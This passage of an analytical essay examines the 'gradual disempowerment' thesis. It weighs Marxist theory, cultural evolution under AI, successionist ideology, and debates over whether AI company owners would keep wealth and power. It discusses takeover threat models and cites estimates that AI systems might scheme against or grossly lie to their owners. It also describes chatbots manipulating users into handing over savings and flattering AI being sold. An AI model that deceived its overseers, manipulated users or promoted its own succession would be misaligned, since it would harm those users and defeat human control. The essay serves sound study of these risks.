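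The prediction assumes that capitalism can't continue once firms stop needing workers. But firms might go on trading, growing and buying up land and energy with hardly any human employees. In Marx's terms such an economy would create almost no new value, but most economists reject his theory of value, and a firm can acquire land whether or not he was right. The impersonal domination Marx described would then continue, but firms would no longer depend on workers, and that dependence had limited how badly firms could treat them.

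### Whether impersonal domination excuses the owners

One objection to this view is that it excuses the owners, and Marx's own words support the objection. In the preface to *Capital*, he says that he deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories", and that his approach is less able than any other to hold a person responsible for relations that have made him what he is. A factory owner who worked children for fourteen hours a day could have quoted this in his defence. He could have added that his competitors did the same, and that if he had stopped, he would have gone out of business and the children would have worked for one of them. The head of a social media company can make much the same argument about a feed that keeps teenagers awake.

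Marx's preface excuses owners less than it first seems to. He does not blame individuals for the economic relations they live in, but he leaves open whether they can be blamed for what they do within them, and he says he is not painting capitalists in rosy colours. He also explains that he gave so much space to English factory legislation because he thought other countries could learn from it. A legal limit on working hours binds every competitor in the country at once, so an owner who says that only competition prevents him from treating his workers better has good reason to welcome one. If he pays lobbyists to defeat it, he needs another reason, such as competition from abroad.

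Adorno replied more harshly, criticizing people so impressed by historical tendencies that they dismissed political intrigues as mere coincidences. One of his examples was a meeting in January 1933 at the home of the Cologne banker Kurt von Schroeder, where Hitler and the politician Franz von Papen began the negotiations that won Hitler the backing of some German industrialists and financiers. Adorno called such actions "acts of freedom". The men involved were identifiable individuals, and competition for profit did not force them to make Hitler chancellor.

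Everyday authority is harder to judge. Mau (2023), in *The Despotism of Subsumption*, an extract from his book, calls the capitalist's authority at work "merely the form of appearance" of capital's impersonal power. This is plausible for wages, since even a generous boss can't pay far more than her competitors for long, but much less plausible for whether she shouts at people. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, a scholarly article on Mau and another recent reader of Marx, makes the more careful claim that competition "strongly" conditions how capitalists behave. How far this excuses them depends on how free they are to act differently. A founder who holds most of the votes in a very profitable company has much more freedom than the owner of a struggling local newspaper.

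### From "nobody rules" to "nobody benefits"

The writers discussed here, Adorno most reluctantly, argue for versions of the claim that nobody rules, meaning that no person or group can change what the system requires. None of their arguments depends on the claim that nobody benefits, which would mean that every group, owners included, is worse off than it would be under some stated alternative. Most of the writers plainly assume that owners gain.

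Their position still contains much of what Kulveit and colleagues argue, including that the process continues although nobody chose it and that anyone who stops taking part soon loses her place to someone else. There is even a way to argue from it that owners might be worse off. Marx looked forward to a society whose ruling principle would be the full and free development of every individual, presumably including the former capitalists. If free development matters more to a good life than wealth does, a rich mill owner might have been better off in such a society. By that standard, nobody benefited from capitalism even in 1867. Marx did not make this argument on the owners' behalf, and most of them would surely have preferred to keep the mill. They clearly gained compared with a more modest alternative, such as the same economy with its profits shared equally.

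This tradition therefore does not show that AI could produce a culture that benefits nobody. An owner who dislikes the culture around her can still pay for a school, an orchestra or a newspaper that she does like, just as the Manchester manufacturers could pay for foreign wine. The claim needs a further argument that her money would stop buying the culture she wants, or that the culture around her would still harm her by more than she gains as an owner.

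The claim also requires that the economic system no longer need people, and in culture that means audiences as well as workers. As long as a song earns money only when someone chooses to listen to it, listeners' tastes limit what a company can profitably release, much as workers' need to eat limited how little a mill owner could pay. Fraudulent streams are already a small exception, since they earn money without a listener.

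## The view that culture could drift from every human interest

Culture has always depended on people. Someone had to make up each song, story or custom, other people had to like it enough to keep it, and some of them had to live long enough to teach it to their children. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on this dependence. They think it stopped the most destructive cultures from lasting, and that it will weaken as AI systems take over creating, choosing and passing on culture.

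In *Position*, the version of their paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with what they want. One is explicit control, through voting and choosing what to buy. The other is taking part in these systems, because a system that can't run without people often ends up suiting them even if nobody planned it.

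### Why ruinous cultures tended to die out

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) explains the evolutionary part of the argument with Black Forest cake. Cooks vary the recipe, some versions spread more widely than others, and each copy resembles the one it came from. Those conditions are enough for evolution. A version may spread because it tastes better, uses local ingredients or photographs well. A recipe's effect on the people who cook and eat it changes how many people cook it next time, which provides the feedback that Elster found missing in Marxist explanations.

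Human cooks also limit which recipes can exist. No cake recipe runs to millions of words, because nobody could remember it or pass it on, and no recipe in circulation kills the cook. People rarely notice these limits because they have never seen a culture without them.

Kulveit's main example is the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856, in what is now South Africa. A young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy now, and Kulveit concludes that it disappeared along with the community it destroyed.

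But the Xhosa survived as a people, and one reader commented on the essay that they now number more than nine million. Anyone could also see that the ancestors had not risen as prophesied, so survivors had good reason to give up the belief however much food they had left. A belief can therefore disappear because its believers die or because they find out that it is false. Machines that copy beliefs don't starve, but they might still detect a failed prediction, so replacing human hosts with machines would not necessarily remove both checks.

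David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also co-wrote the paper, mentioned the Cathars in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI. He described this medieval Christian sect as rejecting both violence and sex. A group with such rules will have trouble defending itself or raising a next generation. A crusade and then the Inquisition destroyed the Cathars. Conquest favours groups that fight well, whether or not their members have good lives.

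The limit ruled out customs that destroyed their followers faster than those followers could recruit others, but it never guaranteed a good culture. Kulveit accepts that the worst ideologies to survive have tended to direct their harm at other groups. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on the argument, calls the protection "weak but real". Duvenaud thinks it has already weakened, even without AI, because rich societies can survive bad customs for longer and, if the whole world shares one culture, no healthier neighbour is left to replace it. He credits the economist Robin Hanson with this worry.

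Horkheimer and Adorno would hardly have agreed that culture suited people's interests before AI. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar doubt about social systems in general. It argues that if these systems were never well matched to human interests, everything that follows needs re-examining. The argument about culture can survive this objection, because it requires only that culture's dependence on people kept it from becoming worse than it was.

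### What changes when machines do the copying

Sahoo argues that earlier technologies amplified what people did in culture, while AI could in principle replace them. A printing press copies a pamphlet, but a person still has to write it, pay the printer and care enough to hand it to a neighbour. AI could write the pamphlet more cheaply, decide who sees it, and take the place of the neighbour. Sahoo considers this last change the most serious, because people work out what they believe by talking with others.

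Researchers who study cultural evolution accept much of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites Brinkmann and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that machines are changing how cultural variants arise, how they spread and which ones last. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes recommenders that filter sources and generative models that recombine existing culture, but it predicts that human and artificial systems will come to depend on each other. If machines still depend on people for new material or approval, people keep some of the protection they had before.

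A pizza recipe shows how a variant can spread through both people and AI systems. Kulveit recounts that in May 2024, Google's AI began advising people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce. The idea came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Cooks who learned only from one another would never have settled on this recipe. But people did much of the copying, since one wrote the joke and another wrote the article, and glue has not caught on as a pizza ingredient.

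Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change both which cultural variants succeed and how fast new ones appear. Either claim could be true without the other.

Kulveit explains the change in selection by comparing ideas to germs. A germ that kills its host too quickly has little time to infect anyone else, so very deadly germs tend to spread poorly. But when a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, its success depends on the main host, so selection does not limit how deadly it is to the other species. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, people would be the occasional host, and an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined every person who believed it.

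The change in speed matters because people usually learn to resist a harmful idea after it has hurt somebody. A family that lost its savings in a pyramid scheme warns the children about the next one. AI systems can produce and test new variants far faster than people can. According to Sahoo, Kulveit and colleagues worry that societies would have no time to develop such "antibodies".

But faster cultural change doesn't by itself favour harmful ideas over useful ones. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) combines an experiment with a simulation and finds that human groups can learn and preserve strategies discovered by a machine, if people can understand them and see that they work. Its motivating example is the board game Go, where human players have adopted moves from AI systems. It also notes that such cases are still rare outside games.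 Faster change gives people less time to correct mistakes, so it is most dangerous when selection has also stopped favouring ideas that suit them.

### A small model of the change in selection

A little arithmetic, devised for this report with invented numbers, makes the change in selection easier to follow. The model does not come from Kulveit and colleagues.

Suppose that AI systems do a share *s* of all copying and people do the rest. A variant has a growth rate *h* when it spreads through people and *m* when it spreads through machines. In each round, the number of copies is multiplied by

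growth = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s*·*m*

Variant A is the custom of inviting the neighbours to dinner once a month. It spreads well among people (*h* = 1.2), and AI systems only sustain it (*m* = 1.0). Variant B is the belief that a chatbot is one's only true friend and deserves one's savings. It spreads poorly among people (*h* = 0.9) because believers soon have few friends to pass it on to, but chatbots repeat it readily (*m* = 1.3).

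When AI does a fifth of the copying, A's growth is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.16, and B's is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.98. The dinners spread and the belief slowly dies out. When AI does four fifths, the belief grows faster than the dinners. The table shows both variants over ten rounds, starting from 1,000 copies of each.

| AI's share of copying | A's growth per round | B's growth per round | Copies of A after ten rounds | Copies of B after ten rounds |
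|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 4,411 | 817 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2,594 | 2,594 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1,480 | 7,305 |

B overtakes A once AI does more than half of the copying, even though neither variant has changed and people like the dinners as much as before. B stops shrinking much earlier, when AI's share passes a quarter. Between a quarter and a half, both variants grow but A grows faster, so someone who looked only at which was more popular would see no cause for concern.

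Even in the last row, the dinners become more common but make up a shrinking share of the culture. This is close to relative disempowerment, the milder of Kulveit and colleagues' two scenarios. Absolute disempowerment requires B to hurt people as well as outnumber A, for example by taking the savings that used to pay for the dinners, and the equation does not include that harm.

Speed determines how long each round of copying takes. Suppose B starts with one copy for every hundred of A, and AI does four fifths of the copying. B overtakes A after 29 rounds. If a round takes a year, parents have time to see what happened to the first believers and warn their children, but if it takes a day, B is ahead within a month.

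The model tracks how popular a variant is but leaves out whether it benefits people. Clickbait, which is Duvenaud's example, spreads well among people who regret watching it, and a variant that machines copy more often could be good for everyone. The model also treats AI's share of copying as fixed and the same for both variants, though a chatbot's popularity might raise that share.

Most importantly, the argument leaves out that somebody decides what machines copy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that humans also select among AI systems, so human preferences shape how machines behave. If customers abandoned chatbots that asked for their savings, companies would train the habit out, and B's growth through machines would fall. A fall from 1.3 to 1.0 would be enough to stop B from ever overtaking A, as long as people did any copying at all. The chatbot's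 owner could make the same change without waiting for complaints. So the argument works only if neither customers nor owners correct what machines copy.

### Whether machine culture would be hostile or only indifferent

Removing a limit on harm is different from causing harm. Most viruses that live in other animals never make people ill. A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the argument proves too much, because most of the world's ideas can spread without the Xhosa people, yet the world's culture has not evolved to destroy them. Another reader replied that ideas that can spread without a group should evolve without regard to that group, rather than evolve to harm it.

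A culture that formed without regard for human needs could still be bad for people, since it might suit them only by luck, much as a building designed for cars is seldom comfortable to live in. This is a reason to expect that such a culture wouldn't help people, but it doesn't show that it would ruin them.

Kulveit gives a better answer, that people have things worth taking. He doesn't expect another cattle-killing, and thinks successful variants are more likely to persuade people to spend their resources on having machines spread them further. In the model, B's believers give their savings to a chatbot. If the money pays for more computing power, and the chatbot uses it to win more believers, B grows because it harms its believers, which supplies the missing push towards harm.

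The answer works only while people still have something to give. Duvenaud makes this point about political power. He argues that as long as humans hold votes or vetoes that matter, there is strong selection for machines that can change people's minds or get votes of their own. Once people have lost that power, there may not be much pressure to take more from them. On this account, rich and powerful people would be the best targets, at least early on.

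When another reader of the essay asked for concrete cases, Kulveit listed several. People might agree to upload their minds to computers, or to "merge" with AI in a way that made them puppets. They might plug themselves into something like Nozick's experience machine, or accept ever tighter limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm. He also imagined ideologies that claim to have solved morality and ask people to sacrifice their wealth for fairly arbitrary ends.

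The reader accepted that many people would probably use their wealth badly but didn't think this made AI a special crisis. Compared with the best use of the money, someone who wastes a fortune on her own foolish ideas may lose almost as much as someone who is talked out of it by a machine. This reply is persuasive if her loss is measured against the best life she could have had, but less so if it is measured against the life she has now, which her own foolishness may leave intact but the machine might take from her.

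Good AI systems might also protect people. An assistant that served its user's interests could warn her about the chatbot trying to get her savings. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But he cautions that everyone can see a disaster coming and still fail to act together, and that governments and companies may not let ordinary people have assistants that serve only them. The second problem applies much less to a company's owners, who could presumably keep the best assistants for themselves.

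### Why owners would not be exempt

Kulveit and colleagues write about humans in general and say little about owners as a group. In the conference version, they warn of a loss of human influence and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which includes anyone who owns an AI company. But people might lose influence at very different times and to very different degrees, so the case that owners would lose influence too has to draw on what Kulveit and Duvenaud have said since.

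Money helps an owner get what she wants, but it doesn't stop her from coming to want the wrong things. Imagine the founder of an AI company who reads news summaries written by her company's assistant. Her staff, her friends and her children's teachers all use the same assistant. Over ten years she comes to believe that her fortune should go to building more machines, and that leaving it to her children would be selfish. She could afford to found a newspaper that argued the opposite, but she no longer sees any reason to. Kulveit argues that economic power and the vote don't help someone whose preferences have been captured, and adds that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle.

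Sahoo calls this kind of loss "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but a change in their values looks to them like a change of mind. Kulveit expects the process to feel fine, because the culture will include an explanation of why human disempowerment is good.

This is close to Marcuse's theory of false needs and faces the same objection, that a want can come from outside a person without being harmful. Any harm to the founder therefore has to show in how she lives. For example, she may sleep badly, lose touch with her children, and regret the gift when a friend shows her accounts she had not seen. If none of that happens, it is much less clear that she has lost anything.

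Marcuse, however, thought that false needs kept in place an existing order that somebody gained from. In Kulveit's account, nobody has to gain from the founder's change of heart, and the belief spreads because it is good at spreading.

### An ideology that might appeal to owners

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) describes an ideology that could spread in this way. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit considers it false and dangerous, but most of the essay is about why it might catch on whether or not it is true.

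Kulveit's explanation begins with the discomfort of people who build advanced AI. Most of them know the argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, yet they are working to bring such minds about sooner, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. Other people feel some of the same discomfort. They are sad that machines may outdo them or afraid of a catastrophe, but they have also learned from a few centuries of progress that new technology usually makes life better. Ideas that relieve this discomfort have an advantage over ideas that don't. According to Kulveit, the most comforting ideology would tell people who work on AI that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good.

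Most of the ideas that could support such a drift already exist. Some people emphasise human cruelty and irrationality, which makes the loss of humanity seem less bad. Others argue that AI systems are or soon will be conscious, and that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which suggests that they should inherit the world as children do. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. Page is an owner, so the idea has at least some appeal among owners.

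Kulveit also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which borrows from the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, to show how admiration for power and conquest could feed successionism. But in the quoted passage Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is roughly the opposite view. Like Andreessen, an owner can love technology and power without wanting to be replaced by machines.

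Kulveit claims that the discomfort grows the closer someone is, socially, to the development of advanced AI. Founders and major investors are about as close as anyone can be, so if this is right, they would be among the first to need a comforting story. Their wealth would not protect them, because the discomfort comes from how they acquired it.

Owners have other comforting beliefs available, though. Kulveit mentions two, that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI and that the risk isn't very high. Both relieve the strain and let a founder keep her company, fortune and place in history, whereas accepting successionism means welcoming her own replacement. If owners adopt whichever belief is most comfortable, many will probably adopt one that also suits their interests. Kulveit himself calls successionism a less common result.

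Kulveit gives quotations rather than counts, so his essay can't show how many owners hold the view or whether discomfort led them to it. The same explanation would fit nearly any belief about AI. For example, a critic of the industry may also enjoy feeling like a hero on the right side of history. Explaining why a belief is comforting also doesn't settle whether it is true, which Kulveit acknowledges by leaving his counter-arguments to an appendix.

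AI systems can carry the ideology as well. Kulveit argues that in unmoderated settings the chatbot personas that do best claim to be conscious and form bonds with users, while AI companies push against this, often instructing their models to deny being conscious. He thinks the overall effect is unclear. If the companies succeed, they will have shown that owners can still change what their machines pass on, an ability that owners will lose according to the argument for drift.

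### What Duvenaud adds about people at the top

Duvenaud has said more about powerful people than the paper does. He compares humans who own a huge machine economy to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land, political connections and ties to many of the entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went elsewhere. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He says much the same of kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads.

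These comparisons show that a group that owns nearly everything at the start of a great change may not own it at the end, but they don't show that everyone can lose. The new wealth that aristocrats missed out on went to manufacturers and, eventually, to many workers, and the power that kings lost went to parliaments. For the comparison to support a loss to all humans, the new wealth and power would have to go to machines, or to nobody in particular.

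Duvenaud says that no one is steering global culture today, and that even a single world power would find it very expensive to control. But he describes technology executives as "the ultimate people who are forming an alliance with the AIs". He expects them to be among the winners, at least for some time, while people with less to gain from AI try to protect what they value in the present civilisation. That sounds more like a conflict between groups of humans than a loss they all share.

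*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson's reply to the paper, argues that human buyers would still decide what culture gets made. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised this objection, Duvenaud largely agreed that it would hold for as long as people have money, since some AI systems would keep making films and songs that humans would pay for. But he worried that this market would be tiny beside a faster economy in which machines deal mostly with other machines, and that those machines could overrun the human market whenever they had a reason to. He added that the market might survive indefinitely if property rights held and people kept control of their institutions.

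## The view that owners would still benefit

Davidson's point about human buyers is part of a larger argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that culture becomes more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive, and that most people could lose their income and political influence, but he doubts that everyone could. As long as AI systems do roughly what the people in charge of them want, he expects power concentration, in which a few humans keep or gain control and the benefits while most people lose both.

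Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans in a world that has solved the technical problem of getting AI to do what people want. He spent a couple of days on the post and calls it very rough.

### Who would have the money

If AI makes human labour worthless, wages disappear, but profits and rents still go to whoever owns the factories, land and computers. Davidson points out that these owners are human. People who lived on wages lose their economic power, but humans as a whole don't. Even if AI systems made every film, a film that no human wanted to watch would still lose money. He thinks the same commercial pressure would reach even the culture that AI systems pass to one another, because people with money would prefer to deal with systems that are good for them.

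AI systems might one day earn wages and save them, but Davidson thinks they would have little to save. Anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of a system, so the copies would undercut one another until each earned barely enough to pay for the computers it runs on. If they earned more, governments could tax it. One commenter objected that, by this reasoning, competition should also eliminate companies' profits and keep them from growing, yet some companies earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of the computers, though he expected them to come close.

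Some writers on economics expect even more concentration than Davidson does. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, revive Thomas Piketty's thesis that inequality keeps growing unless wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because tools are worth less when there are too few workers to use them, so accumulating tools raised the value of labor. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit on inequality disappears. Patel expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up "controlling all the galaxies". The essay describes a global progressive tax on capital as "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme" (quoted in economist Brian Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Economic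 Forces, 2026). In an interview with the research group Forethought, Trammell adds that inheritance would matter far more than it does now.

The gap between rich and poor might also stay the same. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument in which everyone has an AI investment adviser of about the same quality, so everyone earns the same return and keeps the same share of a growing economy. People who made fortunes just before the change would then stay rich forever. Whether the gap stays the same or widens matters a great deal to a person who starts with nothing, but some humans end up extremely rich either way.

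*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives another reason to expect this. When every investor can use AI to analyse public information, the difference between them is how much money they have to act on it. They may then do best by pooling their capital and letting a few decision-makers, "human or AI", pursue the highest return. This is good for their income, but those who hand their decisions to an AI fund manager give up some of the control that is supposed to protect them.

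### Whether money protects its owner from bad culture

Davidson also thinks people would learn from one another's mistakes. Someone who falls for an exploitative culture will visibly do badly and lose status and money, so other people, including the next generation, will copy those who do well by choosing culture that helps them flourish. Ruinous customs could therefore die out without killing anyone, as long as people did enough of the copying.

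This works today partly because people have to earn a living. A trader who stays up all night with an artificial girlfriend will probably lose his job, and his colleagues will notice. If he lived on dividends from an AI company, he would be paid however he spent his nights. The income that keeps owners rich would also remove one of the penalties for living badly. His friends might still see that he was unhappy, but it would be less obvious.

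In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit objected that economists tend to take consumers' preferences as given, while culture largely determines them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore shape the demand that is supposed to keep producers in check. As an example, he wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and through it what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind the accounts.

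Davidson replied that any ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence too, and that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. The example shows that a fortune won't keep out cheap ideas. But Kulveit also says that the people posting these ideas earn most of their money from payments for their posts, and Musk owns the platform, so he could presumably change what it pays for. If he is reading things that are bad for him, he still has more control over their supply than almost any other reader.

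Another reply came from a commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf, who asked why humans already produce clickbait if human ownership is such a protection. Each company makes whatever gets the most clicks, because a competitor will if it doesn't. A woman who holds shares in ten such companies may be appalled by what her son watches, but the companies have no reason to consult her. She still receives a share of their profits, so whether she is worse off overall depends on how much the money matters to her compared with the effect on her son.

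### A few leaders with good advice

Much of Davidson's confidence comes from how few people would have to cooperate. He counts a handful of leading countries and AI companies, controlled by dozens of people. If AI does what its users want, these leaders could have honest and extremely capable AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and the leaders would have strong reason to prevent it. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. At worst, Davidson suggests, a leader could sit in a bunker while AI representatives competed on her behalf, then come out and control whatever they had won.

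He adds that a slow loss of power gives people time to see what is happening. If everyone is losing power, nobody has a selfish reason to let the loss continue, unlike in a coup, where somebody powerful wants the coup to succeed.

Kulveit thinks this view misunderstands how large institutions work. The person nominally in charge of a state or a big company often serves it more than they control it. If AI systems working for the American government were loyal to the state, humans would only rubber-stamp their decisions. If they were loyal to the president, the president would be a dictator, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Kulveit compares the first case to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes in Britain. Its predecessors in the thirteenth century collected customs for a king who had a lot of say in what people paid and could spend the proceeds. The king's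 name is still on the letters, but he now has little say in what people pay or how the money is spent.

Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI systems' goals. Another reader pointed out that English kings did notice they were losing power. Charles I and James II both tried to rule against Parliament; Charles was executed and James was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the monarchy lost power mostly because one group of humans took it from another by force or the threat of it, which gives little support to the idea that everybody could quietly lose power.

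Good advice may not be enough, though. A commenter asked Davidson why political leaders so often appoint and listen to bad advisers now. Davidson partly conceded the point, saying he thought AI advisers were less likely to warn people that they were missing a much better future than to warn them that they were about to die.

Leaders might also understand the advice and go ahead anyway. One of the paper's authors imagined an owner who accepts a deal in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI takes over everything she has and does as it pleases. Once some owners take such deals, the others have to take them too or fall too far behind to matter. Each owner then does best by taking the deal, although all of them would be better off if none did. But a hundred years is longer than most people live, so an owner who cares mainly about her own lifetime would still be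 better off than she is today, even if she would have done better still had everyone refused.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for such arguments. Concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts that one will lead to the other has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Competition between owners could be part of that explanation, but it would also have to be true that the owners couldn't agree on binding limits and that no government would impose them.

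### The demand for one concrete story

The longest discussion of this problem took place in the comments on the paper's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Fabien Roger, one of those researchers, argued that power concentration was the more likely result, and Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's authors, replied.

Roger expected that AI makers who wanted to prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements could easily do so, that no powerful society would give highly productive AI systems strong property rights before it trusted their values, and that no country would think it worth fighting a war that might destroy humanity. He was not very sure of the first. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI systems able to replace humans would scheme against them, and perhaps a 10% chance that systems would lie grossly even without scheming and despite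 some effort to stop them. If all three conditions held, he thought, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could change it.

Douglas mostly agreed with the conditions but doubted that owners know so much even now. He knew very little about what the companies he held shares in were doing, and he had the impression that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens inside their own firms. Roger replied that shareholders get the profits anyway, and that if they wanted to fund art, or fill the world with happy lizards, they probably could. A retired teacher with a pension fund, for example, couldn't name three of the companies she partly owns, but her pension still arrives every month. Owners who don't know what a firm is doing lose control over it, but they keep the income as long as the people or machines running the firm still have to pay them.

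Douglas was more worried about harm that nobody in particular decides on. A chief executive who finds her company doing something bad can shut down the department responsible. But if every competitor is doing the same thing and her company can't survive without it, shutting the department down may ruin the company without reducing the harm much. He also thought that much of the damage from bad business practices comes from ruthless optimisation rather than outright lies, so honest AI systems wouldn't prevent it. He expected the condition on property rights to be the first of Roger's three to fail. Even if AI systems had no legal rights, competition would push people to let them make the decisions.

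Roger still couldn't see where the money went, so he asked for a "simple caricature scenario" with plausible steps, ending with AI systems spreading through space and pursuing values that no human shared while the remaining humans slowly starved. He asked how the shareholders had lost their purchasing power, and why, if people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods, no politician would win an election by promising to stop. He could imagine a state pouring money into huge AI projects, but found it much harder to imagine that no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician would get massively rich from them.

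A third commenter compared the situation to climate change, where decades of clear warnings have not produced enough action. Roger thought the official climate reports were less gloomy than that, and wondered why the world was so prosperous if cooperation was so difficult. The comparison also supports Roger's side because oil companies and their shareholders made a great deal of money while the climate got worse. A failure to cooperate can therefore be terrible for the world and still make some people richer.

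Davidson comes closer to supplying the story Roger wanted in the part of his notes where he argues against himself. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. To keep up, an owner has to use very capable AI systems that divert more than 99% of what they produce to projects of no value to any human and leave her the rest. People come to think this is fine, because otherwise they would have to admit that they were helping to waste the future. Companies stop selling AI that tells the truth about the waste. A shrinking minority of sensible people invest carefully to keep some influence. Countries can't agree to stop because each side would have to let the other's AI inspect its systems, and neither trusts the other's AI.

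Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely. The story also falls short of what Roger asked for. Nobody in it has to starve, and Davidson says the elites have only weak selfish reasons to resist because they aren't going to die. They lose what they could have done with the resources of the universe. Everyone is worse off than they would have been in that future, but an owner who keeps even a hundredth of an enormous economy may still be far richer than today.

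The story also depends on AI systems keeping most of what they produce. Davidson tried a version in which AI could serve its users faithfully. For that version, he had to suppose that companies sell flattering AI because customers like it, then deceive themselves about what they are selling, until even the owners have no honest adviser. He thought this less likely, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth and companies could keep honest models for their own use.

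### How an owner's share could leak away

Kulveit also pointed Davidson to a May 2024 argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge tried to explain the decline of the aristocracy, which Duvenaud also uses as a comparison. Railways, canals and factories needed enormous investment, and the aristocrats held most of the capital. If owning capital at the start had been enough, they should have ended up owning the factories too.

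Part of Millidge's answer is that he expects owners of capital to know as little about businesses that AI systems run as landlords knew about cotton mills, so some of the profit would stay with the systems. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all of a tenant's surplus. But he didn't know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner, who did know, kept the difference.

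He also doubts that owners could invest in everything. An index fund buys shares in established companies, but much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Some of these grow from a small loan and never need an outside investor. Duvenaud similarly said in the 80,000 Hours interview that ordinary people had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI, which were then private. As Davidson replied to a version of this argument, such barriers help the humans already inside and give AI systems no advantage over them.

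Millidge's central point is that a small leak adds up. Suppose the original owners keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round, where a round is a period of growth in which new firms appear and old ones shrink. After 100 rounds, their share is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37% of what it was. Millidge thinks the real rate is much worse, and that established owners probably capture less than half of the value in each economic generation. At exactly half, they would have less than 1% left after seven.

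But this is only their share. If the whole economy grows by 10% a round, it is about 13,800 times larger after 100 rounds, and the owners' wealth has changed by

(1.10 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5,000

They have lost almost two thirds of their share but are about 5,000 times richer. The table shows the results for other rates with the same growth.

| Share kept each round | Share left after 100 rounds | Wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
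|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 5,000 |
| 95% | 0.6% | about 80 |
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.37 |

If the economy grows 10% each round, the owners become poorer only if they lose more than about 9% of their share each round. If they lose less than that, they still get richer, but more slowly than the rest of the economy.

Even the first row may understate the owners' share, because it assumes that each round they lose a hundredth of everything they hold, including what they had before the round began. If they instead keep their old wealth and miss out on only a hundredth of the new wealth it earns, they still have 91% of their original share after 100 rounds. Dilution alone then can't make them poorer, because they lose only part of their gains. They would become poorer only through bad investments, heavy taxes or having their property taken.

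Millidge expects people with significant capital to earn high returns if they invest it well, and thinks that almost everyone might live in far greater comfort than today while the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He notes that a minor rich person with a country house is probably better off now than a powerful lord was several hundred years ago, if only because of modern medicine. Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on the announcement by Kulveit and colleagues. He asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing, observing that people don't generally regret the decline of the aristocracy.

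### When a smaller share becomes a loss

A smaller share does hurt when people are bidding for something whose supply can't grow with the economy. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy, about 13,800-fold, owners whose wealth has grown 5,000-fold can buy only 37% as much land as they could at the start, though they can buy far more of almost everything else.

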